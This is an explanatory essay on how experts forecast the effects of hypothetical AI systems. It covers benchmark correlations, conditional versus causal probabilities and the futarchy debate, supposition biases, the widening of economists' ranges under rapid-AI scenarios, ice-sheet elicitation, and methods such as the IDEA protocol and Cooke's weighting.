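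Several scores together predict performance better than one. Zhu took 96 model configurations with results on the same twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work or the use of software tools. He tried to predict each of those four from the other eleven, and a simple average of the eleven scores explained 77% of the variation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found that one number per model predicts its scores well, although some models have specialities. A forecaster who sees a high science score is therefore right to expect better performance on a test of office work.

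It is less clear whether a high benchmark score predicts better performance on a task that no developer has trained for. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because customers want versatile models and developers pay to improve each ability. Past scores would look much the same in both worlds. The second largest pattern in Epoch AI's data slightly favours the contingent world. Anthropic's Claude models are unusually good at working as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits what the company has chosen to work on.

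Other results suggest that some abilities are separate. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a single factor explains 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. But one of those benchmarks, a coding test, has a correlation of only 0.04 with a hard test of general knowledge. Some correlations in that study come from as few as five models, so this one could be due to chance.

Time inflates all these correlations, because a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost any test, just as a ten-year-old beats a four-year-old at both spelling and running. Zhu found that release date accounts for about half of the variation in the general factor. The correlations are therefore less useful for predicting whether the better of two models at programming is also better at biology when both were released in the same month. They are also less useful when a question assumes that a model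 reaches a score years early, because the other abilities that usually come with that score may have depended partly on the extra years of research.

Correlations also describe the order of models, while a forecaster is usually given a score, such as 90%. Zhu built a price index for AI from benchmark scores. Removing the benchmarks suspected of contamination left the order of the models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but moved the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. All of these studies also compare tests with other tests, not with effects on employment or crime.

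### Seeing a score and causing one

The economist in the first example put the chance of a large fall in programmers' jobs at 30% if a model reached 90%, and at 10% otherwise. To see how much of that gap an investment boom could explain, suppose that her detailed views are these:

| Chance of a large fall in jobs | Score reached | Score not reached |
|---|---|---|
| Investment boom | 35% | 30% |
| No boom | 10% | 5% |

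Reaching the score adds only five percentage points to her forecast, raising it from 30% to 35% if there is an investment boom and from 5% to 10% if there isn't. She thinks there is an 80% chance of a boom in the futures where a model reaches the score, and a 20% chance in the others. Her conditional forecasts are then 0.80 × 35% + 0.20 × 10% = 30% and 0.20 × 30% + 0.80 × 5% = 10%, as before. Fifteen of the 20 points between them come from the higher chance of a boom in the futures where a model reaches the score.

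Statisticians write P(Y|do(S)) for the probability of Y if someone brings about S without changing anything that came before it. The economist gives the score a 60% chance, so her overall probability of a boom is 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.20, or 56%. Bringing about the score wouldn't change that probability, so P(Y|do(S)) is 0.56 × 35% + 0.44 × 10%, or 24%. The same calculation for preventing the score gives 19%.

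A government that sees the score and wants to know what to prepare for needs the 30%. If it is deciding whether to stop a company from building the model, it should compare 24% with 19%. The instruction "assume that a model scores 90%" doesn't make clear which of these the expert should give. English grammar marks the difference to some extent. The indicative "If a model has reached 90%, there has been a boom" is a sensible guess about the world, while the subjunctive "If a model were to reach 90%, there would be a boom" is a claim about what the model would cause. *Four Approaches to Supposition*, by Eva, Shear and Fitelson, treats the two kinds of supposition separately.

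The same distinction has led to a long argument about prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. A conditional market cancels all bets unless some condition is met. Under the proposal called futarchy, a government or company would open such a market for each option and choose the one with the best predicted result. The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, objects that these markets estimate P(Y|S), the probability of outcome Y given that option S is chosen, when a decision requires P(Y|do(S)), the probability of Y if S is imposed regardless of the circumstances that usually lead to it. For example, people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they also tend to be richer and thinner and to smoke less, and randomised trials suggest that supplements help little. Dynomight credits *Prediction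 Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post, with first making the point in full generality.

The problem remains even when the market makes the choice. Dynomight imagines a market on two coins. The coin with the higher price will be flipped, and all bets on the other will be cancelled. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, which has a 59% chance of being heads. A is the better choice for anyone who wants heads, but traders will pay more for B, because if somebody discovers that it always lands tails, its price will collapse and they will get their money back. A user of the prediction site Manifold tried this, and B's price rose to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. The article calls the set-up artificial, since people rarely know such exact odds or that the truth will come out just before a decision.

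In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, the economist Robin Hanson defends futarchy, which he proposed. He agrees that these prices are misleading, but says this is because new information arrives after traders set a price and before anyone decides. He suggests letting people with inside information trade, announcing when a decision is about to be made, or making some decisions at random. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he argues that conditional and causal estimates differ only if the decision uses information not reflected in the prices. In reply, Dynomight asked for the exact assumptions under which prices would equal P(Y|do(S)).

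Hanson's remedies are hard to apply to benchmark scores. Nobody can randomly decide whether a model reaches 90%, and developers know far more about their unreleased models than outside forecasters do. Suppose a company releases a strong hacking model only after finding that its safeguards work. The probability of serious damage given a release could then be low, even though releasing the same model without that check would be dangerous. A reader who took a correct low forecast as proof that the model was harmless would be wrong.

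### How people respond to a new system

Suppose criminals succeed in 25% of their attacks without AI and 50% with a new model. If their targets use the same model to find and repair flaws, and this halves the criminals' chances, the success rate returns to 25%. An expert who assumes defences stay the same will forecast twice as many successful attacks, while one who assumes they improve this much will forecast no change. The question in the hacking workshop did not specify which to assume. The virology survey handled this better by asking about safeguards separately.

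Defences and regulation take time to put in place, so when a model reaches a score can matter as much as the score. Companies that sell synthetic DNA would have less time to start screening their customers if a dangerous model arrived in 2026 than if it arrived in 2035. But an unexpectedly early score might alarm a government into acting sooner. An expert told to assume an early date has to guess which of these would happen, and most surveys don't ask for that guess.

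People also adapt to AI in ways that change the effect being forecast. METR warns that maintainers' standards may shift substantially as agents write and review more code. A maintainer who receives hundreds of AI-written changes a week might become stricter, or might become more lenient and let another model do the reviewing. Either response would change how useful a model with a given score is, even if the model itself stayed the same.

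A forecast can provoke a response that changes the outcome. If experts warn of an epidemic and a government tightens its controls, the epidemic may never happen. The experts would then appear wrong, although they may have been right about what would have happened without the warning.

### Supposing and learning

The definition of conditional probability implies that if a forecaster learns S and nothing else relevant, her new probability for Y should equal the P(Y|S) she gave beforehand. *Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people behave this way.

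In the first experiment, 40 students saw decks of 20 cards, each card showing a dog or a duck below a green or yellow square. Each card appeared for about half a second, too briefly for the students to keep count. The student then shuffled the deck and drew a card face down. Half of the students saw one part of the card, such as the green square, and estimated the probability that the hidden part was a dog. The others saw neither part and estimated the probability of a dog supposing that the square was green. The correct answer was the same for both groups. Students who had seen part of the card were off by 9 percentage points on average, and those who had only supposed what it showed were off by 16. A second experiment with new decks and 40 new students gave errors of 13 and 21 points.

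The third experiment is closer to forecasting because it concerned events that happen only once. Sixty students estimated Bill Clinton's chances in various states in the 1992 presidential election. One group watched the experimenter look up whether he had won or lost one state, then estimated the probability of the same result in another. A second group only supposed that he had won or lost the first state, and a control group heard nothing about a first state.

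| Group | Average probability | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the first result | 64% | 0.18 |
| Supposed the first result | 53% | 0.25 |
| Control | 51% | 0.29 |

Learning a result raised the students' estimates by 13 points over the control group, but supposing it was true had almost no effect. Students who only supposed it also had a Brier score no better than if they had answered 50% every time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people may be unable to imagine how they would think if they believed what they are asked to suppose. As an example, they ask the reader to consider how discovering lions roaming the neighbourhood would change the probabilities of other events.

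There were only 20 students in each group, and AI experts usually have more than a few seconds to think. In the election experiment, the learning group also knew more about how Clinton had done overall, because by the fifth question each student in it had seen five real results, while those in the supposing group had seen none. This wasn't a problem in the card experiments, where each deck was new.

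If experts on AI have the same difficulty, their answers to a conditional question will be close to their unconditional forecasts. This may be why some forecasts in METR's pilot hardly changed when participants assumed a high RE-Bench score, although people who already expect a high score have little reason to change their forecasts. The same experts might change their forecasts much more when a model actually reached the score.

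### Imagining an outcome

Thinking about a possibility can also make it seem more likely. In the usual experiment, as Hirt and Markman describe it, participants who imagine a future event or explain how it might happen then rate it as more probable than participants who do neither. According to Koehler's review of such studies, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), this happens because people explain how something could be true by temporarily assuming it is and asking how well it fits the evidence. While they do so, they see the problem in terms of that assumption, look for different information, interpret what they find in its favour and pay less attention to alternatives. The added confidence remains afterwards.

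Koehler argues that any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true is enough to increase their belief in it. This doesn't contradict the election experiment, which measured how much supposing one thing changes belief in another. Someone who answers a question about an AI that matches top virologists may then think such an AI is more likely than before. If she also has to write down how it could lead to an epidemic, she may think the epidemic is more likely too.

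An elicitation can therefore produce forecasts that are too low or too high. Experts may give the assumed score too little weight, which makes their forecasts too low if the score is a sign of danger. They may also overestimate the risk because they can vividly imagine a path to disaster. These experiments can't show which error is larger in the virologists' 1.5%. They also cast doubt on Molly's example of the expert who moved from 10% to 13%, because thinking longer about how an event might happen could have raised the figure even if the expert had learned nothing.

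## Why do estimates spread out for systems that nobody has seen?

Economists gave wider ranges when they were told to assume very advanced AI, even though the assumption should have narrowed them by removing one source of uncertainty.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Nearly all the economists had written about AI, growth or technology. The survey took eight hours on average. Participants forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, first unconditionally and then assuming each of three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. The scenarios describe AI's abilities in words, without benchmark scores.

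| Scenario | Software | Research | Robots | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells | Do the dishes as fast as people | 47.4% |
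| Rapid | Better than every freelance engineer | Years of work in months or days | Help in any home or factory | 14.0% |

AI counted as having an ability only if it could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today, which a benchmark score alone doesn't show. The scenarios didn't specify how many people would use the systems, and the instructions warned that regulation and habit could delay adoption.

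| Economists' forecast for 2030 | Median | Pooled 10th to 90th percentile range |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth, unconditional | 2.5% | 0.73–4.56% |
| Yearly GDP growth, rapid scenario | 3.3% | 1.21–6.42% |
| Labour force participation, unconditional | 61.0% | 56.9–65.2% |
| Labour force participation, rapid scenario | 59.1% | 53.1–64.4% |

The ranges for labour force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) and GDP growth (averaged over five years) are both more than a third wider in the rapid scenario. The researchers fitted a probability curve to each economist's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, then averaged the curves. The pooled ranges therefore reflect both how unsure each economist is and how much the economists disagree.

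### How an assumption can widen a range

In an example with invented numbers, Ana and Ben forecast growth in a slow and a rapid scenario, and both give each scenario a 50% chance. The standard deviation measures how far the result is likely to be from the growth each of them expects.

| | Ana expects | Ben expects | Standard deviation for each of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1% | 3% | 2 points |
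| Rapid | 2% | 6% | 3 points |

Variance is the standard deviation squared, and it is convenient because it splits into parts that add up.

1. **Each person's own uncertainty.** The variance is 4 in the slow scenario and 9 in the rapid one, an average of 6.5.
2. **Disagreement between people.** In the slow scenario Ana and Ben are each 1 point from their shared average of 2%, which gives a variance of 1. In the rapid scenario they are each 2 points from 4%, which gives 4. The average is 2.5.
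3. **Differences between scenarios.** The two averages, 2% and 4%, are each 1 point from the overall average of 3%, which gives 1.

The total is 10, of which 65% is their own uncertainty, 25% is disagreement and 10% comes from not knowing which scenario will happen.

Fixing the scenario removes only the last part of the variance, leaving 4 + 1 = 5 in the slow scenario and 9 + 4 = 13 in the rapid one. The average of these is 9, which is less than the unconditional variance of 10. Knowing the scenario can never increase the variance on average, but it can increase it in a particular scenario. Ana and Ben's unconditional range is narrower than their rapid one because it gives half its weight to the slow scenario, in which not much happens.

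In the survey, the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 also spread out more under the rapid scenario. Their pooled standard deviation was 1.49 points unconditionally, 9% lower when the researchers excluded that scenario, and 33% higher when they assumed it. Karger and colleagues attribute 78.7% of the total variance to the economists' own uncertainty within scenarios, 16.1% to disagreement among economists within scenarios, and 5.1% to differences between the rapid scenario and the other two combined.

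Both of the larger parts grow in the rapid scenario. Calculated from the published shares, the standard deviation of a typical economist's own forecast was about 1.3 points in the slow and moderate scenarios and 1.7 in the rapid one. Disagreement between economists grew proportionally more, with the standard deviation of their individual expectations rising from about 0.5 points to 1.0.

Disagreement also grows with time. For labour force participation in 2050, disagreement within scenarios accounts for 39.7% of the variance in the economists' forecasts and 61.7% of the variance in forecasts by people who work on AI. In the rapid scenario, the economists' pooled range for that year runs from 44.8% to 64.7%. The top of the range is higher than today's rate, and the bottom would mean that tens of millions of people had left the workforce. Forecasts don't always spread out more in the rapid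 scenario, however. For median household income in 2030, the pooled standard deviation was almost the same as in the other scenarios.

### Do experts disagree about AI or about the economy?

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. Cunningham thinks most of this disagreement is about what AI will be able to do. Karger and colleagues quote him as writing that it "is about the AI, not about the economics".

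Two of the estimates show what he means. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who gave the lowest estimate, assumed that AI could affect a fifth of the tasks people do at work, and that less than a quarter of those would be worth automating within ten years. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh got 18% growth a year by assuming that AI could do every task within 20 years. The two estimates assume AI with different abilities, and they might have been much closer if all three economists had assumed the same AI. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares the same two estimates and uses three questions to explain the gap, the first of which is what kinds of work AI can do.

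The survey tested this idea by giving every economist the same three scenario descriptions. The economists disagreed about which scenarios were likely. A quarter gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But these differences account for only 0.3% of the variance in their growth forecasts, while disagreement about growth within scenarios accounts for 16.1%. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy.

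They have some further support from the LEAP panel, which answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. The median economist on that panel gave the rapid scenario a 20% probability, twice as high as in the main survey. The median unconditional forecast for growth to 2030 was 2.5% in both surveys.

However, the published figures imply that, on average, these economists think even the rapid scenario would add only about one percentage point to growth, so disagreement about AI could never have explained much of the variance in their forecasts. The 0.3% is the variance of their probabilities for the rapid scenario, multiplied by the square of the gap between average growth in that scenario and in the other two, as a share of the total variance. If the economists had disagreed as much as possible, with half certain of the rapid scenario and half certain it wouldn't happen, the variance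 of their probabilities would have been 0.25. Multiplied by 1², that is still only about 11% of the actual total variance of 2.2. For people who think the rapid scenario would add 15 points, growth forecasts would depend far more on how likely they consider it.

Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that each scenario bundles many abilities together, so two economists who both assume rapid progress may have different systems in mind. The calculation would count the resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about economics. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so one economist might imagine AI that only just meets the description while another imagines something far more capable. The researchers think this matters little, because participants who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in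 robotics.

Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also hides some disagreement about AI. A quarter of the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 16.8% or less and a quarter gave it 60% or more, a much wider split than for the rapid scenario. But their median growth forecasts for the slow and moderate scenarios differ by only 0.6 percentage points, so combining them probably changes the totals by one or two per cent of the variance.

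The sample may matter more. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts and ended up with 121, and they say that few of them may hold the most extreme views about AI. On the other hand, Cunningham's list exaggerates how far apart people's beliefs are. Its estimate of 30 points comes from an Epoch AI model whose lead author, Ege Erdil, has written that he doesn't expect such growth in the US over the next ten years.

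Published estimates differ by a factor of hundreds, probably in large part because they assume different AI. But economists given the same description still have plenty to disagree about, and the description in this survey was far more detailed than "a model scores 90%".

### What makes the ranges grow

An economist who forecasts growth without assuming a particular scenario can look at how much it has varied since the war. In the rapid scenario, she has to choose something to compare AI with. Many of the economists chose electricity, cars or personal computers, all of which took decades to raise productivity. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, reports that those who expected the most growth tended to write about scientific breakthroughs instead. No past case shows which comparison is right, because none of those inventions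 could do research or run a company. Estimates therefore spread out both because an economist who takes several comparisons seriously will give a wide range and because economists who settle on different ones will disagree.

Some effects may also depend on thresholds. A company that can automate nine of a job's ten tasks still needs somebody for the tenth, but it may need nobody once it can automate all ten. In Korinek and Suh's model, as Cunningham summarises it, wages fall by about 85% once automation passes a critical level, because labour is no longer scarce.

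Suppose, using invented numbers, that labour force participation will be 60% if AI stays below a certain threshold and 45% if AI passes it. If the chance of passing the threshold is p, the standard deviation of participation is 15 × √(p(1 − p)) percentage points.

| Chance of passing the threshold | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2.1 points |
| 30% | 6.9 points |
| 50% | 7.5 points |
| 98% | 2.1 points |

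When a forecaster moves from a weak system to a strong one, her estimate may rise from 2% to 30%, and her range will widen a great deal even though she knows more about the system. The range needn't keep widening as systems improve. The system in the last row is so capable that it has almost certainly passed the threshold, and she can be nearly as sure about it as she was about the weak one. Uncertainty is greatest for systems that may or may not have passed the threshold, and the rapid scenario, in which AI beats people at most tasks but not all, may be one of these.

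Forecasters also picture different systems. Under the rapid scenario, the median economist expected care and service workers to make up 57% of the labour force in 2050, up from about 46% today. The people who work on AI expected 50% and the public expected 42%. Robots can help in any home in that scenario, so it's odd that economists expected the share to rise so much. They may have thought that people will still want human carers, or they may have pictured clever software and largely forgotten about the robots. The cybersecurity experts had to imagine even more because they were given only a benchmark task, and their ranges were also wider for the harder Cybench tasks.

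Finally, errors multiply when forecasters go from what a system can do to how much it will be used, and from use to its effects. Acemoglu's estimate is a good example because he published each factor. He assumed that AI could affect 20% of tasks, that automating 23% of those would be profitable within ten years, and that this would save 27% of the labour costs on each. Multiplying these figures together, and then by labour's share of the cost of a task, gives a total productivity gain of 0.71% over the decade.

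Suppose each of the three factors could be too high or too low by up to a factor of two. If all three errors go the same way, the total could be off by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which gives a range from 0.09% to 5.7%. If the errors are independent, some will usually cancel. The squares of their logarithms then add up, which gives a factor of 2 to the power of √3, or about 3.3, and a range from 0.2% to 2.4%. That is still much wider than the range for any one factor. The factors for today's AI rest on at least some measurements, but for a system nobody has seen, each could easily be wrong by more than a factor of two.

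Ranges also widen when the expected effect is larger, even if the forecaster's proportional uncertainty stays the same. If a forecaster expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points to growth, give or take a factor of 3.3, the range is 0.03 to 0.33. If the forecaster expects 1 point with the same factor, the range is 0.3 to 3.3, which is ten times as wide. Some of the widening in the survey may therefore reflect larger expected effects rather than greater proportional uncertainty.

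### Ice sheets at two and five degrees

Climate scientists have faced a similar problem for longer. Nobody has watched an ice sheet respond to five degrees of warming, and computer models of ice sheets have severe limitations. In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019), 22 experts met at two-day workshops in the US and Britain and estimated how much melting and sliding ice would raise sea levels. They were told to assume that the world would be 2 °C or 5 °C warmer by 2100 than before industrialisation. The researchers fixed the temperature rather than emissions so that uncertainty about how strongly the climate reacts to emissions wouldn't affect the estimates for ice. Karger and colleagues fixed AI capabilities for much the same reason.

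| Rise in sea level from ice sheets | Median | 5th to 95th percentile range |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, 2 °C | 26 cm | 3–81 cm |
| By 2100, 5 °C | 51 cm | 7–178 cm |
| By 2200, 2 °C | 72 cm | 5–231 cm |
| By 2200, 5 °C | 130 cm | 5–750 cm |

The ranges widened here too. For 2100, most of the widening is in proportion to the rise in the median. Going from 2 °C to 5 °C doubles the median and makes the range 2.2 times as wide. For 2200, the same change makes the range 3.3 times as wide, while the median rises only by a factor of 1.8.

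Much of the difference comes from East Antarctica. The experts' median estimate of its contribution to sea-level rise by 2200 is 2 cm at the lower temperature and 6 cm at the higher one, while the 95th percentile rises from 34 cm to almost 4 metres. Bamber and colleagues explain the long upper tails by instabilities that greater warming could set off. In a later paper, *Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) report that the movement of East Antarctic ice matters only in the 22nd century and only at high temperatures. A threshold should affect forecasts in this way, raising the highest estimates much more than the median.

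The comparison with the economists isn't exact. Bamber's experts gave no unconditional forecast, so their results correspond to the difference between the slow and rapid scenarios, not the difference between assuming a scenario and assuming none.

Climate experts also disagree about effects when they are given the same cause. Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues (2010), in *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories*, asked 14 experts how much the world would warm between 2000 and 2050 under given amounts of forcing, which is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate. Even for a moderate increase in forcing, the experts' median estimates ranged from 0.8 °C to 1.8 °C. Economists who think about advanced AI have much less in common to start from than these experts, who shared the same physics and records, so it's unsurprising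 that the economists still disagree when given the same scenario.

### Too wide or too narrow?

The interval score gives a rule for how wide an 80% range should be. Raising the top of the range by one point always adds one point to the forecaster's penalty, but it removes ten if the result lies above the new top. She should therefore keep raising the top while she thinks the chance of a result above it is more than 10%. A wide range is good judgement if the extra width covers results that really might happen.

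Learning more about a system can give experts reason to widen their range. In 2018, Bamber's experts gave a wider range for sea-level rise under 2 °C of warming than a similar group had given for 3.5 °C in an earlier study. Between the two studies, researchers had found new ways for ice sheets to lose ice, including the collapse of tall ice cliffs into the sea. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* uses the term "negative learning" for this. If the newer range is reasonable, the older one was too narrow, and nobody could have known that from the older group's confidence.

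A pooled range can be too wide even if every expert is well calibrated, because it adds the disagreement between experts to the uncertainty each of them has already stated. Karger and colleagues built their pooled range to show the full variety of opinion, and they warn that it isn't necessarily the most accurate forecast. For their main results, they took the median of the economists' 10th percentiles and the median of their 90th percentiles. In the rapid scenario, this gives a range of 1.2% to 5.5% for growth to 2030, while the pooled range reaches 6.4%. The range based on medians better shows what a typical economist believes, while the pooled range is more useful for planning for the case that one of the more worried economists is right.

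We can sometimes tell that ranges are too narrow before we know the result, which is useful for conditions that may never be met. If two experts give 80% ranges for the same quantity under the same condition and the ranges don't overlap, at most one of the two can contain the answer, which is a success rate of no more than 50% when they were aiming for 80%. Some of the ranges in Zickfeld's study didn't overlap, but each expert thought those ranges had only a 50% chance of containing the answer, so they should expect one out of two to be right.

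When estimates can be checked against results, they mostly turn out to be overconfident. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections* gives the example of physicists, who were overconfident in their estimates of the speed of light and the mass of the electron even though they were measuring things that already existed. In the AI Digest survey, the ranges for benchmark scores were about right, but those for AI companies' revenue were too narrow.

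The economists' ranges for rapid progress may therefore be too narrow, even though they are wide. In that scenario, the median economist's range for growth around 2050 is 1% to 7%. This leaves only a 10% chance of growth above 7%, even though AI would have outperformed people at most mental and physical tasks for twenty years. An economist who thought there was a 15% chance that Korinek and Suh's model described such a world would have to put the top of the range near 18%.

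The economists had reason to be cautious, since power stations and data centres take years to build and no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. These are good arguments for a low median but weaker ones for being 90% sure, because the scenario itself is unprecedented. Karger and colleagues also suspect that participants relied too much on past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently next to each question.

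A few participants doubted that the question would still make sense, and a range for GDP growth can't express that doubt. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some of those who expected high growth said it was unclear whether an economy in outer space would count towards American GDP, and others said the United States may no longer exist.

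## Which ways of asking give better answers?

Survey designers decide how to describe a hypothetical AI system, what to ask about it and how to combine the answers. Ideally they would choose the methods that make forecasts more accurate. But few forecasts about advanced AI can be checked yet, so most of the evidence is about whether experts agree with one another, whether they find a question easier to answer, or other measures besides accuracy.

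### Describing the system

The description "a model scores 90%" fits many different systems. In their hacking workshop, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues instead named the hardest task the model could solve, so everyone considered the same task, but they didn't say how reliably the model could solve it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues later defined the hardest task as one that the model solves more than nine times in ten. The model does as well on easier tasks and usually fails on harder ones.

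Experts are also told to infer what else a model could do if it had the skills the task requires. This is sensible because success on a single task isn't what worries people, but experts still have to make the inference without help.

The length of task a model can finish is easier to picture than a hacking puzzle. But "a week's work" means little unless the success rate and the kind of work are specified, because models can manage much longer programming tasks when the results are easy to check.

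An assumed trial result comes closest to a real effect. Experts might suppose, for example, that access to a model doubled the number of beginners who could grow a virus. Murray, Barrett and colleagues mostly use benchmarks because real uplift trials are expensive and the models they test are soon out of date. An imagined trial avoids both problems, but experts must still judge how much a laboratory resembles an attacker's situation.

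Forecasters may agree more when a question describes AI capabilities in terms closer to real work. In METR's pilot, experts' and superforecasters' forecasts were much closer to each other when both groups assumed that AI could do month-long research projects. That doesn't show that their forecasts became more accurate. To test accuracy, researchers would have to give randomly chosen experts different descriptions of the same real system, then compare their forecasts with what the system did.

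Whichever description they choose, organisers can at least supply the missing details. Here is a vague question:

> If an AI model scores 90% on Cybench, how likely is a serious cyberattack?

A more precise version, which settles the points that participants in the workshop had to ask about, might be:

> On 1 January 2028 you learn that a company has released a model that solves a certain Cybench task, and all easier ones, more than 90% of the time, but usually fails on harder ones. Five criminals with ordinary programming skills and a year's experience of language models have three months' access to it, without safeguards. They have already got into the network of a large American company, whose security staff use the same model. What is the probability that they install malware that works for a week before anyone notices? What would the probability be if neither side had the model?

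The words "you learn" make it clear that experts should treat the score as new information, including anything it suggests about the rest of the world. The second question provides a baseline. But the answer now covers only one kind of criminal, one target and one step of an attack, so a government would need dozens of such answers to estimate the total damage.

### Narrow steps or the final outcome

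Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the workshop's paper, doubts that adding up such answers is a good way to estimate damage. In an online exchange with SaferAI, which organised the workshop, he guessed that experts would do better if someone showed them the model, told them everything it can do, and asked how much harm it would cause in a year.

His main argument is that a chain of narrow steps leaves out considerations that could completely change the total. If attacks become very profitable, many more criminals will try them. If companies lose a lot of money, they will spend more on defence. Governments may intervene, and defenders may use the same models to find flaws first. An expert who forecasts the damage directly can allow for all this without writing it as a formula.

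In an example with invented numbers, 100 criminal groups each attempt ten attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $2 million, for a yearly total of $100 million. A new model doubles the success rate, which raises the total to $200 million. If the higher success rate also attracts twice as many groups, the total rises to $400 million. If companies instead improve their defences until the success rate falls back to 5%, the total returns to $100 million.

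SaferAI asks experts how AI would change the number of groups and attempts, but its simulation doesn't link those numbers to the success rate. Murray, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that more criminals would probably try if attacks succeeded more often. SaferAI told Roger that it could add such links, but experts would then have to estimate how strong each one is, and bad estimates might do more harm than good.

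SaferAI defended narrow questions because experts said they were easier to reason about and, in SaferAI's experience, agreed on them more easily. It worried that experts who forecast the total directly would each imagine a different scenario, since they often interpret even narrow questions differently. It also argued that a single total doesn't show which step of an attack AI helps with most.

Roger replied that agreement is a bad reason to prefer narrow questions, and he is right. If experts agree about every step and still expect different amounts of damage, they must disagree about how the steps combine. The organisers' model hides that disagreement because it combines the steps in one way, chosen by the organisers. The workshop's two groups also showed that narrow questions don't guarantee agreement.

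As evidence that splitting a judgement into steps improves accuracy, SaferAI pointed to the textbook *Uncertain Judgements*, which cites three studies from 1988, 1994 and 1996. SaferAI called the studies old and said they might not apply to its kind of model, so they are weak support. Whether splitting helps depends on how people's errors combine. Suppose a direct estimate is typically wrong by a factor of five, and each of four steps is wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of 2 to the power of √4, or 4, which is slightly better than the direct estimate. If the errors all go in the same direction, as they might for an expert who gives too much weight to hacking puzzles, the product is wrong by a factor of 16.

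Murray, Barrett and colleagues keep some steps whole because splitting them into separate methods would leave some methods out. For example, someone may know how often government hackers get into a certain kind of network without knowing all the ways they do it. The researchers also asked one cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, after secretly replacing three of them, and the reasons given for them, with false ones. He objected to all three, which suggests he reviewed them carefully but doesn't show that the other nine were right.

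The two approaches are compatible. Roger wants experts to explain their forecasts and is willing to use answers to narrow questions as evidence for a final judgement. Organisers could ask each expert for the total first and the steps afterwards, then show them the total that the steps imply. Comparing both totals with actual losses from cybercrime after a year or two would be a much better test than the old experiments.

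### Discussion and revision

The workshop followed the IDEA protocol, in which experts write down an estimate before any discussion so that the first speaker can't influence the others' initial estimates. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues published figures for the easiest task from before and after five minutes of discussion. In group B, one expert moved from 75% to 30%, while the others had started close to 25%. That expert had probably misunderstood the question, an error that discussion should correct. In group A, the estimates ranged from 27% to 35% before the discussion and from 28% to 29% after it.

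However, agreement within a group is weak evidence that the group is right, since the groups ended up 34 points apart on the hardest task. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Hanea and colleagues as evidence that this kind of discussion makes answers more accurate. That study is older than the language models they were asking about, so it supports the general procedure but can't show that experts in this field have useful knowledge to share.

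Discussion should help most when people know different things. A review of language models as forecasters, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), reports that models made more substantive revisions and followed one another less when each had different evidence. The experts in the hacking workshop all read the same files. Organisers could instead give one expert reports of real attacks and another records of a model's attempts. However, people may not respond as language models do.

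### Weighting experts by their record

An average gives every expert the same influence. Cooke's method, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, gives more to those who do well on test questions from their field. The organisers know the answers and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain the true answer 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If s is the share of true answers that fell in a band, p is the share that should have, and N is the number of questions, the expert's error is

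2N × the sum of s × ln(s/p) over the four bands

An expert's calibration score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have an error at least as large by chance. The organisers multiply this score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, to get the expert's weight.

Suppose Carla and David each give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for ten test questions. One true answer falls below Carla's range, five fall between her 5th percentile and her median, and four fall between her median and her 95th percentile. Her calibration score is 0.68. Half the true answers fall outside David's ranges, three below and two above, while two fall in the lower part and three in the upper part. His calibration score is 0.014. Even if his narrower ranges earn twice Carla's information score, his weight is 0.028 to her 0.68, and he contributes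 only 4% of the combined forecast.

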